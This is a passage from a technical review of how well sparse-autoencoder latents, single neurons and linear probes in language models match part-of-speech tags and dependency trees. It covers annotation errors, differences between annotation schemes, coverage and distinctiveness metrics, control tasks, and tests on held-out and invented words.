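$$\text{precision} = \frac{950}{1000} = 0.95 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{950}{1050} \approx 0.905 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 950}{1000 + 1050} \approx 0.93$$

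The annotators were wrong about this category on only 150 tokens in 100,000, or 0.15%, yet they cost the latent seven points of F1. In general, if a category has $n$ true members and the annotators miss $m$ and wrongly add $a$, the perfect latent's score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2(n - m)}{2n - m + a}$$

Labeling errors affect rare categories most, because the wrongly added tokens come from the rest of the corpus, which is much larger than the category. The table uses the example's error rates (5% of true members missed, about 0.1% of all other tokens wrongly added) and varies only the size of the category.

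| True members in 100,000 tokens | Missed | Wrongly added | Best precision | Best recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 81 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 5 | 101 | 0.95 | 0.485 | 0.64 |

Symbols in GUM are nearly as rare as the category in the last row. Real errors are less evenly spread than the table implies. Annotators don't mistake "because" for a symbol, for example, and a rare category with unmistakable members may have very few errors. The ceiling for each category therefore depends on which words annotators confuse with it.

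This limit applies only to a latent that tracks the correct grammatical category. A latent that fired on exactly the 1,050 labelled tokens, including the 100 labelled by mistake, would have an F1 of 1. This could happen if the annotators always mislabelled one particular word and the latent also fired on that word.

The best way to find out how much label errors matter is to read a sample of the tokens on which the latent and the labels disagree. Label errors are much more common among these tokens than in the corpus as a whole. Dickinson and Meurers cite a study of a carefully corrected sample of the British National Corpus, whose labels had an estimated error rate below 0.3%. Where an automatic tagger disagreed with those labels, the labels were wrong in 13.6% of cases.

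### Where the schemes differ

Annotation schemes differ in ways that better proofreading wouldn't remove, starting with the number of classes. Marcus and colleagues count 87 simple tags in the Brown Corpus and 197 in the London-Lund Corpus of spoken English, far more than in UD or the Penn Treebank. The Brown Corpus gives "both" the same tag wherever it occurs, while the Penn Treebank uses four different tags for "both the boys", "the boys both", "both of the boys" and "both boys and girls". A latent that fired on every "both" would match a Brown tag exactly but have low precision for all four Penn tags.

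The Penn Treebank has no separate tag for auxiliaries, except modals such as "can". It gives "has" the same verb tag in "has left" and "has a car", whereas UD tags it as an auxiliary in the first and a verb in the second. A verb latent that fires on "has" in both phrases is therefore correct both times under Penn's scheme, but only in "has a car" under UD's.

The trees also depend on the annotation scheme. In "They left after lunch", UD attaches "lunch" to "left" and "after" to "lunch". Stanford Dependencies attaches "after" to "left" and "lunch" to "after", which swaps the depths of the two words.

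Even corpora that follow UD differ from one another and change over time. Zeldes and Schneider report that version 2.7 of EWT relabelled many wh-words (words like "when") as subordinating conjunctions. By version 2.11, GUM's editors had moved wh-words that introduce clauses from subordinating conjunctions to adverbs, to match later changes in EWT. A subordinator latent that fires on "when" could therefore lose precision between releases even if the latent stays the same. GUM also keeps growing, and *GUM Corpus V12* (Zeldes, 2026) gives its size as 291,056 tokens, so a score against GUM means little without the version number. The two corpora also annotate some phrases differently. The number in "Page 3" has a different relation in each, and the head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in EWT and "Hong" in GUM.

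### Whether models follow one scheme

If language models represented grammar the way one annotation scheme does, that scheme would be the natural standard for latents. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) shows that much of UD is easy to recover. Its linear probe found the correct head and relation for an average of 60% of words across treebanks in 13 languages, compared with 88% for a full parser with over a thousand times as many trainable parameters. But a probe trained only on UD can't show that a model's representations fit UD better than they fit another scheme.

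In 2020, Kulmizev and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on UD trees and on Surface-Syntactic UD trees, which treat prepositions and auxiliaries as heads. BERT and ELMo generally fitted UD better, but the result varied by language and layer, and the size of the gap was related to differences in tree shape. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which trees are easier for a probe to recover.

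Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for structure that UD leaves out. They drew on the Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar associated with Noam Chomsky, in which sentences are built in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, most of its contents are closed to further grammatical operations. Chen and Chin compared three types of question:

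- "What did she see him eat?" (bare)
- "What did she expect him to eat?" (infinitival)
- "What did she think he ate?" (finite)

They treat the last verb and its subject as one link apart in all three. For each layer of 13 language models, they trained a matrix $B$ on EWT so that the quantity

$$d(u,v) = \lVert B(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_v) \rVert^2$$

matched the number of links between words $u$ and $v$, where $\mathbf{h}_u$ and $\mathbf{h}_v$ are their activations. If the models encoded only UD distance, the subject and verb should be equally far apart in each question. Instead, in all 13 models and at most layers, they were closer in the finite question than in the bare one and further apart in the infinitival one. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3.

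Chen and Chin suggest, as one possible explanation, that a phase boundary separates subject and verb in both longer clauses, but in the finite clause a larger phase also contains both words and makes their activations more similar. This explanation assumes that words in the same phase should have similar activations, which is not part of phase theory.

They also intervened on the models, leaving the sentence unchanged but replacing the activation at a verb like "expect" with one from a verb like "think", and vice versa. Under the theory, inserting "think" should bring the subject and verb closer together and move "what" further from the subject, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All the predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. This rules out explanations based only on the words between subject and verb. However, an activation for "think" may simply encode that a finite clause is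 likely to follow, which doesn't require phases.

The claim that UD distance stays the same has a more basic problem. Chen and Chin checked it with spaCy, whose scheme is not UD, and their intended analysis makes "him" the subject of "eat". Under UD's guidelines, "him" is generally the object of "see" or "expect". That puts "him" two links from "eat", while "he" is only one link from "ate", so a probe trained on UD should place the finite pair closer together anyway. Chen and Chin acknowledge that attaching "him" to the earlier verb would increase the distance, but they rely on the distance being equal across the three questions. This would not explain the infinitival pair, though the extra word "to" could account for the greater distance there. The study is therefore weak evidence for phases in particular.

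### Whether parts of speech are universal

Linguists also disagree about what the labels refer to. Some hold that categories such as noun and verb are universal, though each language marks them in its own way. Others hold that each language has its own word classes, which linguists discover from how its words combine. On this second view, "noun" is a tool for comparison when applied across languages. A linguist might define it by what words do and what they denote, so that a typical noun refers to an object and a typical verb reports an action. Linguists can then compare English with Finnish without assuming that the two languages share a category.

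Lehmann (2013), in *The nature of parts of speech*, is closer to the second view. He argues that a part of speech combines meaning with structure, that these are largely independent, and that the resulting system is mostly specific to each language. The boundaries between parts of speech move even within English. Denison (2013), in *Parts of speech*, examines recent usage that challenges the usual definitions of pronoun, adjective and noun. "Fun", for instance, is a noun in "we had fun" but behaves like an adjective in "a very fun party".

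How to respond to a latent that fits no tag depends on which of the two views one takes. If parts of speech are universal, we might expect a model that has learned many languages to represent them. A latent that cuts across them would then suggest that the dictionary has divided the category badly or that the tag captures it poorly. But a model may not need a category to predict text, even if that category is universal in human minds. Lehmann argues that the motivation for parts of speech from outside grammar is primarily communicative, not cognitive, which makes it more plausible that text alone would reveal them.

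If the tags are tools for comparing languages, there is less reason to expect latents to match them. UD's 17 classes have to serve every language in the project, and a model of English might group words in a way that suits English better. The latents that track a combined class of "meaningful" words, described earlier, could be an example. A researcher who suspects this can define the proposed class by where its words can appear, for instance after "very", and test the latent on new sentences. A latent that fired on "fun" in "a very fun party" but not in "we had fun" would pass, even if the treebank labelled both as nouns.

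## Whether a part of speech has one latent or many

Bondielli and colleagues tested whether each of the 17 UD tags has its own latent in Llama 3 8B, and by their measure none does. Coordinating conjunctions take four latents, nouns 34 and adjectives 81. These groups also fire on many words with other tags, so the 34 noun latents do not represent 34 kinds of noun.

### Counting the latents a tag needs

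The count starts from the list that Bondielli and colleagues made for each tag by ranking latents by their positive weights in its L1 probe. They go down the list until, on 95% of the tag's tokens, at least one of the latents so far fires. If $T_c$ is the set of tokens with tag $c$ and $L_c^{(k)}$ the first $k$ latents on the list, the coverage of those latents is

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T_c \text{ on which some latent in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ fires}}{|T_c|}$$

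and the size of the tag's group is

$$k_c^{\star} = \min\{k : \text{Cov}_c(k) \ge 0.95\}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 determiners are "the", 25 are "a", 10 are "this" and 5 are other words. If the first latent on the list fires only on "the", the second only on "a" and the third only on "this", coverage rises from 0.60 to 0.85 to 0.95. The group then has three latents, although none represents determiners in general.

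In the table, "Latents in probe" is the number of latents to which the tag's probe gives a nonzero weight. The F1 scores come from one classifier that uses all the groups and picks a single tag for each token. The last column shows how many of the 17 groups fire, on average, on a token with that tag in GUM's test portion. This column and the group sizes follow from ratios that Bondielli and colleagues publish.

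| Tag | Tokens | Latents in probe | Latents in group | Classifier F1 | Groups firing per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 5,854 | 645 | 4 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| Punctuation | 24,563 | 2,129 | 7 | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| Particle | 4,314 | 1,694 | 8 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Determiner | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| Numeral | 3,368 | 1,001 | 12 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Preposition | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
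| Subordinating conjunction | 2,878 | 3,762 | 17 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| Pronoun | 15,197 | 2,623 | 20 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Symbol | 281 | 460 | 26 | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| Auxiliary | 9,682 | 2,651 | 28 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| Noun | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Interjection | 1,860 | 1,010 | 38 | 0.52 | 9.9 |
| Verb | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| Proper noun | 10,144 | 5,252 | 60 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Adverb | 8,556 | 5,218 | 72 | 0.81 | 4.4 |
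| Adjective | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| X (leftovers) | 331 | 916 | 82 | 0.24 | 6.0 |

The eight closed classes need about 15 latents each on average, and the six open classes about 56. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to vocabulary. A few latents for single words could cover nearly all coordinating conjunctions. But 34 words can't make up 95% of the nouns in a corpus as varied as GUM, so some of the 34 latents in the noun group must fire on many different nouns. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because nouns need fewer latents than adjectives or adverbs, which have smaller vocabularies.

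A part of speech may have a good single latent even when the method returns a group of two or more. The method returns a group whenever the top latent on the list fires on fewer than 95% of the tag's tokens. A latent with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.99 would be an excellent match, yet the method would still add a second one. Annotation errors alone can push a perfect latent's recall below 0.95. The group may also be larger than necessary, because the method adds latents in order of probe weight, and a heavily weighted latent may add few new tokens. Choosing latents for coverage might reach 95% with fewer.

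The weights suggest that some tags depend on one latent much more than others do. The top latent has a weight of about 5.5 for determiners and for punctuation, 4.3 for coordinating conjunctions, 2.7 for pronouns and 2.2 for verbs, and in each case its weight is well above the next. For adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs, the largest weights are only 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73, and no latent stands out. So conjunctions and determiners are the most likely tags to have something close to a latent of their own. But a latent with a large weight can still have poor precision, and Bondielli and colleagues don't give the precision or recall of any single latent, so the top determiner latent could just be a latent for "the".

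### What the groups are enough for

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier restricted to these 498 picked the right tag for 87% of tokens in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Its F1, averaged over the 17 tags with equal weight, was 0.76. Bondielli and colleagues also report another evaluation, the source of the table's F1 scores, with an accuracy of 0.89 and an average F1 of 0.81. It covers about 70% of GUM, which suggests that it includes training data, so the cross-validated figures are safer to rely on.

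Accuracy is higher than average F1 because the worst results are for rare tags. For interjections, the classifier's recall is 0.89 but its precision is 0.36, so it labels about 4,600 tokens as interjections when there are only 1,860. For X, the leftover tag, precision is 0.14.

With all the latents, accuracy was 0.88, so the other 130,000 or so add little. A classifier trained on the 4,096 numbers of the raw activation did better, with an accuracy of 0.92 and an average F1 of 0.84, while one trained on the model's context-free input embeddings matched the latents. The dictionary therefore loses some information about parts of speech. Bondielli and colleagues accept this and claim only that latents make it easier to see where the information is. The exact size of the groups matters little for classification, since performance fell by only about five points when they lowered the 95% threshold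 until about a third as many latents remained.

They also replaced some of the 498 latents with random ones from the rest of the dictionary. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when half were random, 0.49 when three quarters were, and 0.24 when all were. This shows that the selected latents carry more information than random ones, but random latents are a weak baseline. Only 192 of the dictionary's 131,072 latents are active on each token, so a random set of 498 has on average fewer than one active latent per token. On many tokens, the classifier would have had no active latents to use. Random latents that fire as often as the selected ones would be a fairer comparison.

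### Why coverage favours latents that fire often

A token counts as covered once one latent fires on it, and the score doesn't drop if that latent also fires on other words. A latent that fires on 96% of nouns and half of all other words would therefore give nouns a group of one if it came first on the noun list. If latents instead each fired on a different 2% of nouns and on nothing else, nouns would need 48 of them, and the tag would look much more diffuse even though every latent had perfect precision.

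The probe gives only limited protection against broad latents. It can give a broad latent a large positive weight and cancel its false alarms with negative weights on other latents, but the coverage calculation leaves out the negative weights.

False alarms also accumulate as a group grows. If each latent in a group of $g$ fires independently on a share $q$ of the other tokens, the share on which at least one fires is

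$$1 - (1-q)^g$$

If $q$ is 1%, a group of four latents fires on about 4% of other tokens, and a group of 81 fires on about 56%. A large group can therefore be unspecific even if each of its latents is fairly precise.

### How often the wrong groups fire

To test how specific the groups are, Bondielli and colleagues built simple sentences around 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". Longer versions add an adjective or adverb and then a punctuation mark. For each word, they recorded which groups fired, meaning that at least one latent in the group was active. The group for the word's own tag fired 94% of the time (recall) but made up only 19% of all group firings (precision). Dividing recall by precision (0.937 / 0.192) gives an average of about 4.9 groups firing per word, at most one of which is right. Recall was lower, between 0.80 and 0.85, for sentences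 with "There is" or "There was".

Part of the problem is that some latents fire on the first word of a sentence whatever its part of speech. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of a sentence beginning with "I", the latents that had fired on "I" fired on the numeral instead. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 19, 22.5 and 26 groups fire per sentence in "I see the dog" and its two longer versions, so each extra word adds about 3.5 groups. If the other words after "I" are similar, "I" accounts for about 8.5. The sentences built on "I walk" also give about eight for the first word. Short sentences therefore make the groups look worse than they would in ordinary text, although 3.5 groups for each later word is still far more than one.

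The test portion of GUM gives a similar picture. For each pair of tags, Bondielli and colleagues calculate $M_{c,c'}$, the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires. From these shares they define the distinctiveness of a tag:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

Distinctiveness is the recall of the tag's own group divided by the average number of groups that fire on a token with that tag. Recall is 0.92 or higher for every tag except symbols (0.89) and X (0.73). Nouns have a recall of 0.949 and a distinctiveness of 0.336, so about 0.949 / 0.336, or 2.8, groups fire on the average noun. For interjections, the number is 0.924 / 0.093, or nearly 10. The mean distinctiveness over all tags is 0.27. If every group fired equally often on every tag, the mean would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

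Bondielli and colleagues explain a distinctiveness of 1 as meaning that a tag's latents fire only on that tag's tokens. Their formula describes the reverse, namely that no other group fires on that tag's tokens. The difference is easy to see with an extreme case. If the noun group fired on every token in the corpus, the distinctiveness of nouns would not fall at all, because the noun group is supposed to fire on nouns. The distinctiveness of the other 16 tags would fall instead. To measure what the explanation describes, the sum would have to run over the tags on which one group fires:

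$$\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c',c}}$$

So the score of 0.336 for nouns doesn't tell us how often the noun group fires on verbs.

Both versions give every tag equal weight, however rare, so neither is the same as precision. If the symbol group fired on 89% of the 281 symbols in the table and on 1% of all other tokens, it would have 250 correct firings and about 1,770 false ones. Its precision would be 0.12, but the second formula would give about 0.85.

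### Which tags overlap

For interjections, Bondielli and colleagues suspect the annotation, since GUM gives this tag to words as different as "like", "well" and "God" when they serve as conversational fillers or exclamations. The first-word effect may be just as important, because interjections often open a sentence and about eight groups fired on the first word of the test sentences. Scoring interjections separately at the start of a sentence and elsewhere would test this.

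Many of the other overlaps are between tags that share words. "After" and "since" can be prepositions or subordinating conjunctions, and the latents for those two tags often fire together. "Drink" can be a noun or a verb. Nouns and proper nouns occur in the same positions, and nouns and adjectives can both come before another noun. Adverbs have the most scattered overlaps, with prepositions, nouns, adjectives, subordinating conjunctions and verbs. Bondielli and colleagues take this as a sign that some adverb latents respond to position or context.

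Auxiliaries are a less obvious case. When Bondielli and colleagues discuss sentences like "I have a dog", they treat "have" as an auxiliary, although UD makes it a main verb there. Recall in these sentences was about 0.98, and "have" is about one word in four, so if their test labels also mark it as an auxiliary, the auxiliary group must usually fire on it. The latents would then be firing on the word "have" both as an auxiliary and as a main verb.

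Neighbouring words also affect which latents are active. Some adjective latents are active in "There is a dog", which has no adjective, and more become active when "loyal" is added before "dog". The latents that fire on the noun also change slightly. English adjectives often come just before nouns, so a latent that responds to the surroundings of nouns could help an adjective probe without being a latent for adjectives.

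A few latents rank near the top for several tags. Latent 72975 is among the ten most heavily weighted for auxiliaries, coordinating conjunctions and particles, and latent 86665 for determiners, pronouns and punctuation. These latents may represent broader groups of function words, or they may respond to position, and the probe weights don't show which.

### Broad latents and early layers

Bondielli and colleagues repeated much of the analysis at layers 2 and 15. The overall results were similar, but the results for individual tags changed a lot.

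| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all groups together | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Latents for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Latents for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Latents for prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Average F1 of the classifier | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

They conclude that the model's representation of parts of speech is stable across layers and that only how it is divided among latents changes. That is reasonable for how well a classifier can recover the tags, but less convincing for the size of the groups of latents, which changes by a factor of seven for subordinating conjunctions between layers 2 and 15. A claim such as "nouns need 34 latents" therefore holds only for one layer of one dictionary.

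Layer 2 also shows that a small group can be misleading. Nouns need only 12 latents there, but distinctiveness is at its lowest, which corresponds to roughly six groups firing on each token. The noun group may be small because layer 2 has latents that fire on a wide range of words, including nouns.

The early layers of Gemma 2 2B have latents of that kind, including the dense latents mentioned earlier. Whether a token is a "meaningful word" (a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb) predicts whether those latents fire, with an AUC of about 0.8. Single parts of speech predict firing less well, even after merging fine distinctions such as singular and plural. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The test used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus.

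This AUC runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, since the label predicts whether the latent fires. Because the label is simply yes or no, the score reduces to the average of two shares:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{token has the label} \mid \text{latent fires}) + P(\text{token lacks the label} \mid \text{latent silent})\big]$$

A latent's precision is the share of its firings that are on tokens in the class. An AUC of 0.8 could mean that one in five of the latent's firings is outside the class and one in five of the tokens it doesn't fire on is in the class, which is a loose match even for the broad class.

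The formula also shows why single tags predict such latents poorly. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words and a quarter of those are verbs. A latent that fired on exactly the meaningful words would have an AUC of 1 for the broad class. Its AUC for verbs would be only 0.625, because verbs would make up a quarter of the tokens it fired on and none of the tokens it didn't. Nouns and proper nouns together make up more of the meaningful words, so their AUC would be higher, as it is in Gemma.

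Some of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one layer 2 pair, one latent fires on words with a lot of meaning, while the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". The dictionary thus appears to use two latents for the two ends of a single scale, which scoring either latent against the 17 tags would not reveal.

The directions of dense latents come from the model's activations, not from a fault in the autoencoder. The researchers removed these directions from activations at layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what remained, and almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense ones still formed. This is only indirect evidence about the meaningful-word latents, because dense latents at such a late layer mostly relate to the model's output.

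### Single neurons

Before large dictionaries were widely available, researchers looked for parts of speech in single neurons. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for 16 tags on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models tended to need fewer neurons for features such as programming languages and facts about people, but the number needed to reach a given F1 for parts of speech hardly changed with model size, which surprised the researchers.

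They suggest two explanations. One is that parts of speech are so useful for predicting text that even the smallest models learn them, leaving little for a larger model to improve. The other is that a larger model has room to replace a general neuron with several narrow ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

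Gurnee and colleagues also give at least two possible reasons why several neurons might predict a category well when one predicts it badly. Each neuron may respond to many unrelated things, so that only their combination identifies the category. Or each may respond to one part of the category, as when different neurons respond to different kinds of athlete. In the second case, usually only one neuron fires at a time, so checking whether the neurons fire together can distinguish the two explanations.

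The same check works for latents. Bondielli and colleagues report that, for most tags, at least 1% to 4% of the tag's latents fire on each of its tokens. For the 81 adjective latents, that could be as few as one to three per adjective. This would fit a category divided among narrower latents, but the percentages are minimums, so more may fire. Recording which latents fire together on each adjective would settle the question.

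Newer models may have cleaner neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six such models with six dense models, in which every token passes through the same network. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons for 58 concepts, including 16 parts of speech. One neuron was often nearly as good as many in the mixture-of-experts models, but usually did much worse in the dense models, where scores rose as the probe gained neurons.

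The advantage held for parts of speech as well as for code, LaTeX and simple text properties, though Herbst and colleagues give no scores for individual tags. It was smaller in Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. Total size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven billion.

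These results don't show that a mixture-of-experts model has one neuron for nouns. Herbst and colleagues score each expert only on the tokens that reach it, so a noun that the router sends elsewhere doesn't count as a miss. A noun neuron in one expert could have an F1 near 1 even if most nouns went to other experts with their own noun neurons. The router can also raise F1 by sending mostly nouns to an expert. The samples start out with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" has an F1 of about 0.95.

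Choosing the best expert gives Qwen3-30B-A3B another advantage. The model has 48 layers of 128 experts, so the reported score for each concept is the best of up to 6,144 probes, compared with 36 or fewer for a dense model. With 5,000 tokens per concept and eight experts per token, the average expert receives about 310 tokens, fewer than 80 of them for testing. Some very high scores could therefore be luck, since Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, with no separate data for choosing the expert. A fairer test would also count a miss for every noun that the chosen neuron's expert never receives.

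## Whether a latent tracks the category or the words in it

A group of latents could match a part of speech even if none of them responds to the part of speech itself. Most English word forms nearly always have the same tag, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "kitchen". Latents for single words like "and" and "but" can therefore cover nearly all coordinating conjunctions, although none represents what these words have in common. Some noun latents must fire on many different nouns, but these could represent clusters of related words, such as animals or rooms, instead of nouns in general.

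Knowing the word is enough to get most tags right. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) cites a 1993 experiment by Charniak and colleagues in which a tagger was right 90% of the time by giving each word its most common tag, regardless of context. "Flour", for instance, can be a verb, but a tagger that always calls it a noun will rarely be wrong. The experiment is older than both GUM and UD, so the figure for GUM may differ. Still, a list of words and their usual tags might achieve roughly the 0.88 accuracy that Bondielli and colleagues got from latents.

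### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They gave each word type (each distinct word form) a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "The" might become a plural noun and "kitchen" a preposition. If $C(v)$ is the random tag of word type $v$, the label of the word $x_i$ is

$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

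whatever the rest of the sentence contains. These labels follow no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

They tried this on the Penn Treebank with activations from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

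| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes predicted the real tags almost equally well. But the larger neural network learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. It also often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "-s", like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them.

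Random tags differ from real ones in two ways that affect what selectivity means. First, each word gets only one tag. As *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, "love" can be a noun or a verb in a control task but never both, so the best possible solution is a lookup table that assigns the most frequent tag to new words. Second, similar words don't get similar tags. A probe that has learned from real tags that "kitchen" and "bedroom" are nouns can classify "bathroom" as one too, but with random tags it has to learn all three separately.

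The score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods. A low control score can therefore mean the probe is bad at memorising or the activations make it hard to tell one word from another.

### Two controls on the same latents

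Bondielli and colleagues ran a control task on their latents. The table shows the result alongside the scores for real tags, including scores from raw activations and from input embeddings, the context-free vectors that tokens start with.

| Input to the probe | Tags | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | Random | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Latents | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Input embeddings | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
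| Raw activations, layer 30 | Real | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Their text gives an average F1 of 0.97 for latents with real tags, but this looks like a misprint. Their table has 0.78, and they describe the gap between real and random tags as 34 to 37 points, close to the differences of 34 and 36 in the table above. They conclude from this gap that word identity plays only a minor role.

The embedding result makes that conclusion hard to accept. A token has the same embedding every time it occurs, so a probe trained on embeddings must give it the same tag each time. Yet this probe did as well as the one trained on latents. The result may even understate how well the word alone predicts the tag, because the probe gets only the first token of a word that is split into several.

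The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A latent might respond to one word, to a class of words wherever they occur, or to a word's role in a particular sentence. If each latent responded to a single word and the latents had nothing else in common, real tags would be about as hard to learn as random ones. The 34-point gap therefore suggests that the latents group words with the same tag in some way. But this grouping could already exist in the embeddings, where nouns may resemble one another before the model processes any context. A latent that fired on "drink" because it is often a noun, even in "they drink", would help with real tags but not with random ones. The control task can't distinguish such a latent from one that fires only on words used as nouns.

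The evidence against single-word latents is weaker for common words. Punctuation and closed-class words other than numerals make up about 53% of the GUM tokens for which Bondielli and colleagues report classifier results. A probe that only memorised the random tags for this short list of forms would have an accuracy of at least 0.53. The reported accuracy on random tags, 0.54, is about what we would expect if the latents identified common words individually. Control scores for each tag would show whether they did, but Bondielli and colleagues give only the overall figures.

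In their test sentences, latents also responded to particular word forms. The percentage of the determiner group that fired stayed the same across sentences where the determiner was always "the", and varied only where the sentences alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner. For auxiliaries, the percentage had two peaks, one for "have" and one for "had", but these forms also differ in tense, so the latents might be tracking tense instead of spelling. Bondielli and colleagues accept that the small size of the closed-class groups isn't direct evidence of abstraction.

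The latents may still carry information from context, even though they score the same as the embeddings. The error rate is 12% for the embeddings and 8% for the raw activations, so context does add information by layer 30. The autoencoder may keep some of this information but lose some about the word, leaving the score unchanged. Hewitt and Liang found a similar case when they compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that processed ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on both, 96.6% and 96.3%, but its accuracy on random tags was about 65% for ELMo and 76% for the untrained network. They concluded that the probe on ELMo's second layer relied less on word identity. Running the control task on Llama's embeddings would show whether a probe on the latents also relies less on word identity.

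### Words the probe or the model has never seen

A more direct test is to change the words while keeping the grammar the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a grammatical feature should persist through such changes, but a feature for a particular word may not.

One way to tell whether a latent tracks the category or the words in it is to hold out whole word types, selecting latents with one part of the vocabulary and scoring them on the rest. A latent for "kitchen" would then not help find other nouns. Bondielli and colleagues didn't hold out word types in their tests. GUM's test portion has new sentences but many of the same words, and their own test sentences use ordinary words like "dog" and "walk".

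For a single latent, it is enough to calculate recall separately for each word type and take the average. If $V_c$ is the set of word types that occur with tag $c$, then

$$\text{recall over types} = \frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{v \in V_c} \frac{\text{occurrences of } v \text{ with tag } c \text{ on which the latent fires}}{\text{occurrences of } v \text{ with tag } c}$$

Suppose a corpus has 20 different determiners and "the" accounts for 60% of their occurrences. A latent that fires on every "the" and nothing else has an ordinary recall of 0.60 but a recall over types of 0.05.

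Indirect evidence suggests that having new words in the test data makes a difference. Hewitt and Liang describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained network supported part-of-speech tagging almost as well as a trained one. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe less training data, the trained network did clearly better. With less data, more of the test words are new to the probe, so memorising words helps less.

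Latents may also be more closely tied to the wording of their examples than raw activations are. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered data. They changed the language in three tasks, and in another three they altered the form of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on latents often performed worse on the altered data than probes on raw activations. None of the tasks was part-of-speech tagging.

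A good score on held-out words would not show whether the model uses the rest of the sentence to identify a word's category. "Bathroom" may be new to the probe, but it appeared many times in the model's training data, and its embedding may already mark it as a noun. Testing whether the model uses the sentence requires words that are new to the model too.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, made such sentences by replacing words in the English Web Treebank's test set with invented ones. They created 1,361 word types by adding regular endings to made-up English syllables from a database. Each invented word replaced a real word with the same detailed grammatical labels, so the correct tree stayed the same. They tested probes trained on normal sentences to recover the links between words, without their direction or type. One probe's share of links found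 fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It still beat the baselines, and for BERT it led context-free word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. With the other probe, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

So the probes had relied partly on what words mean, but they still recovered much of the structure from BERT without those meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drop may be due to the probes and not the models, because the probes had never seen invented words in training. The invented words also kept endings like "-ing", which are clues to the part of speech.

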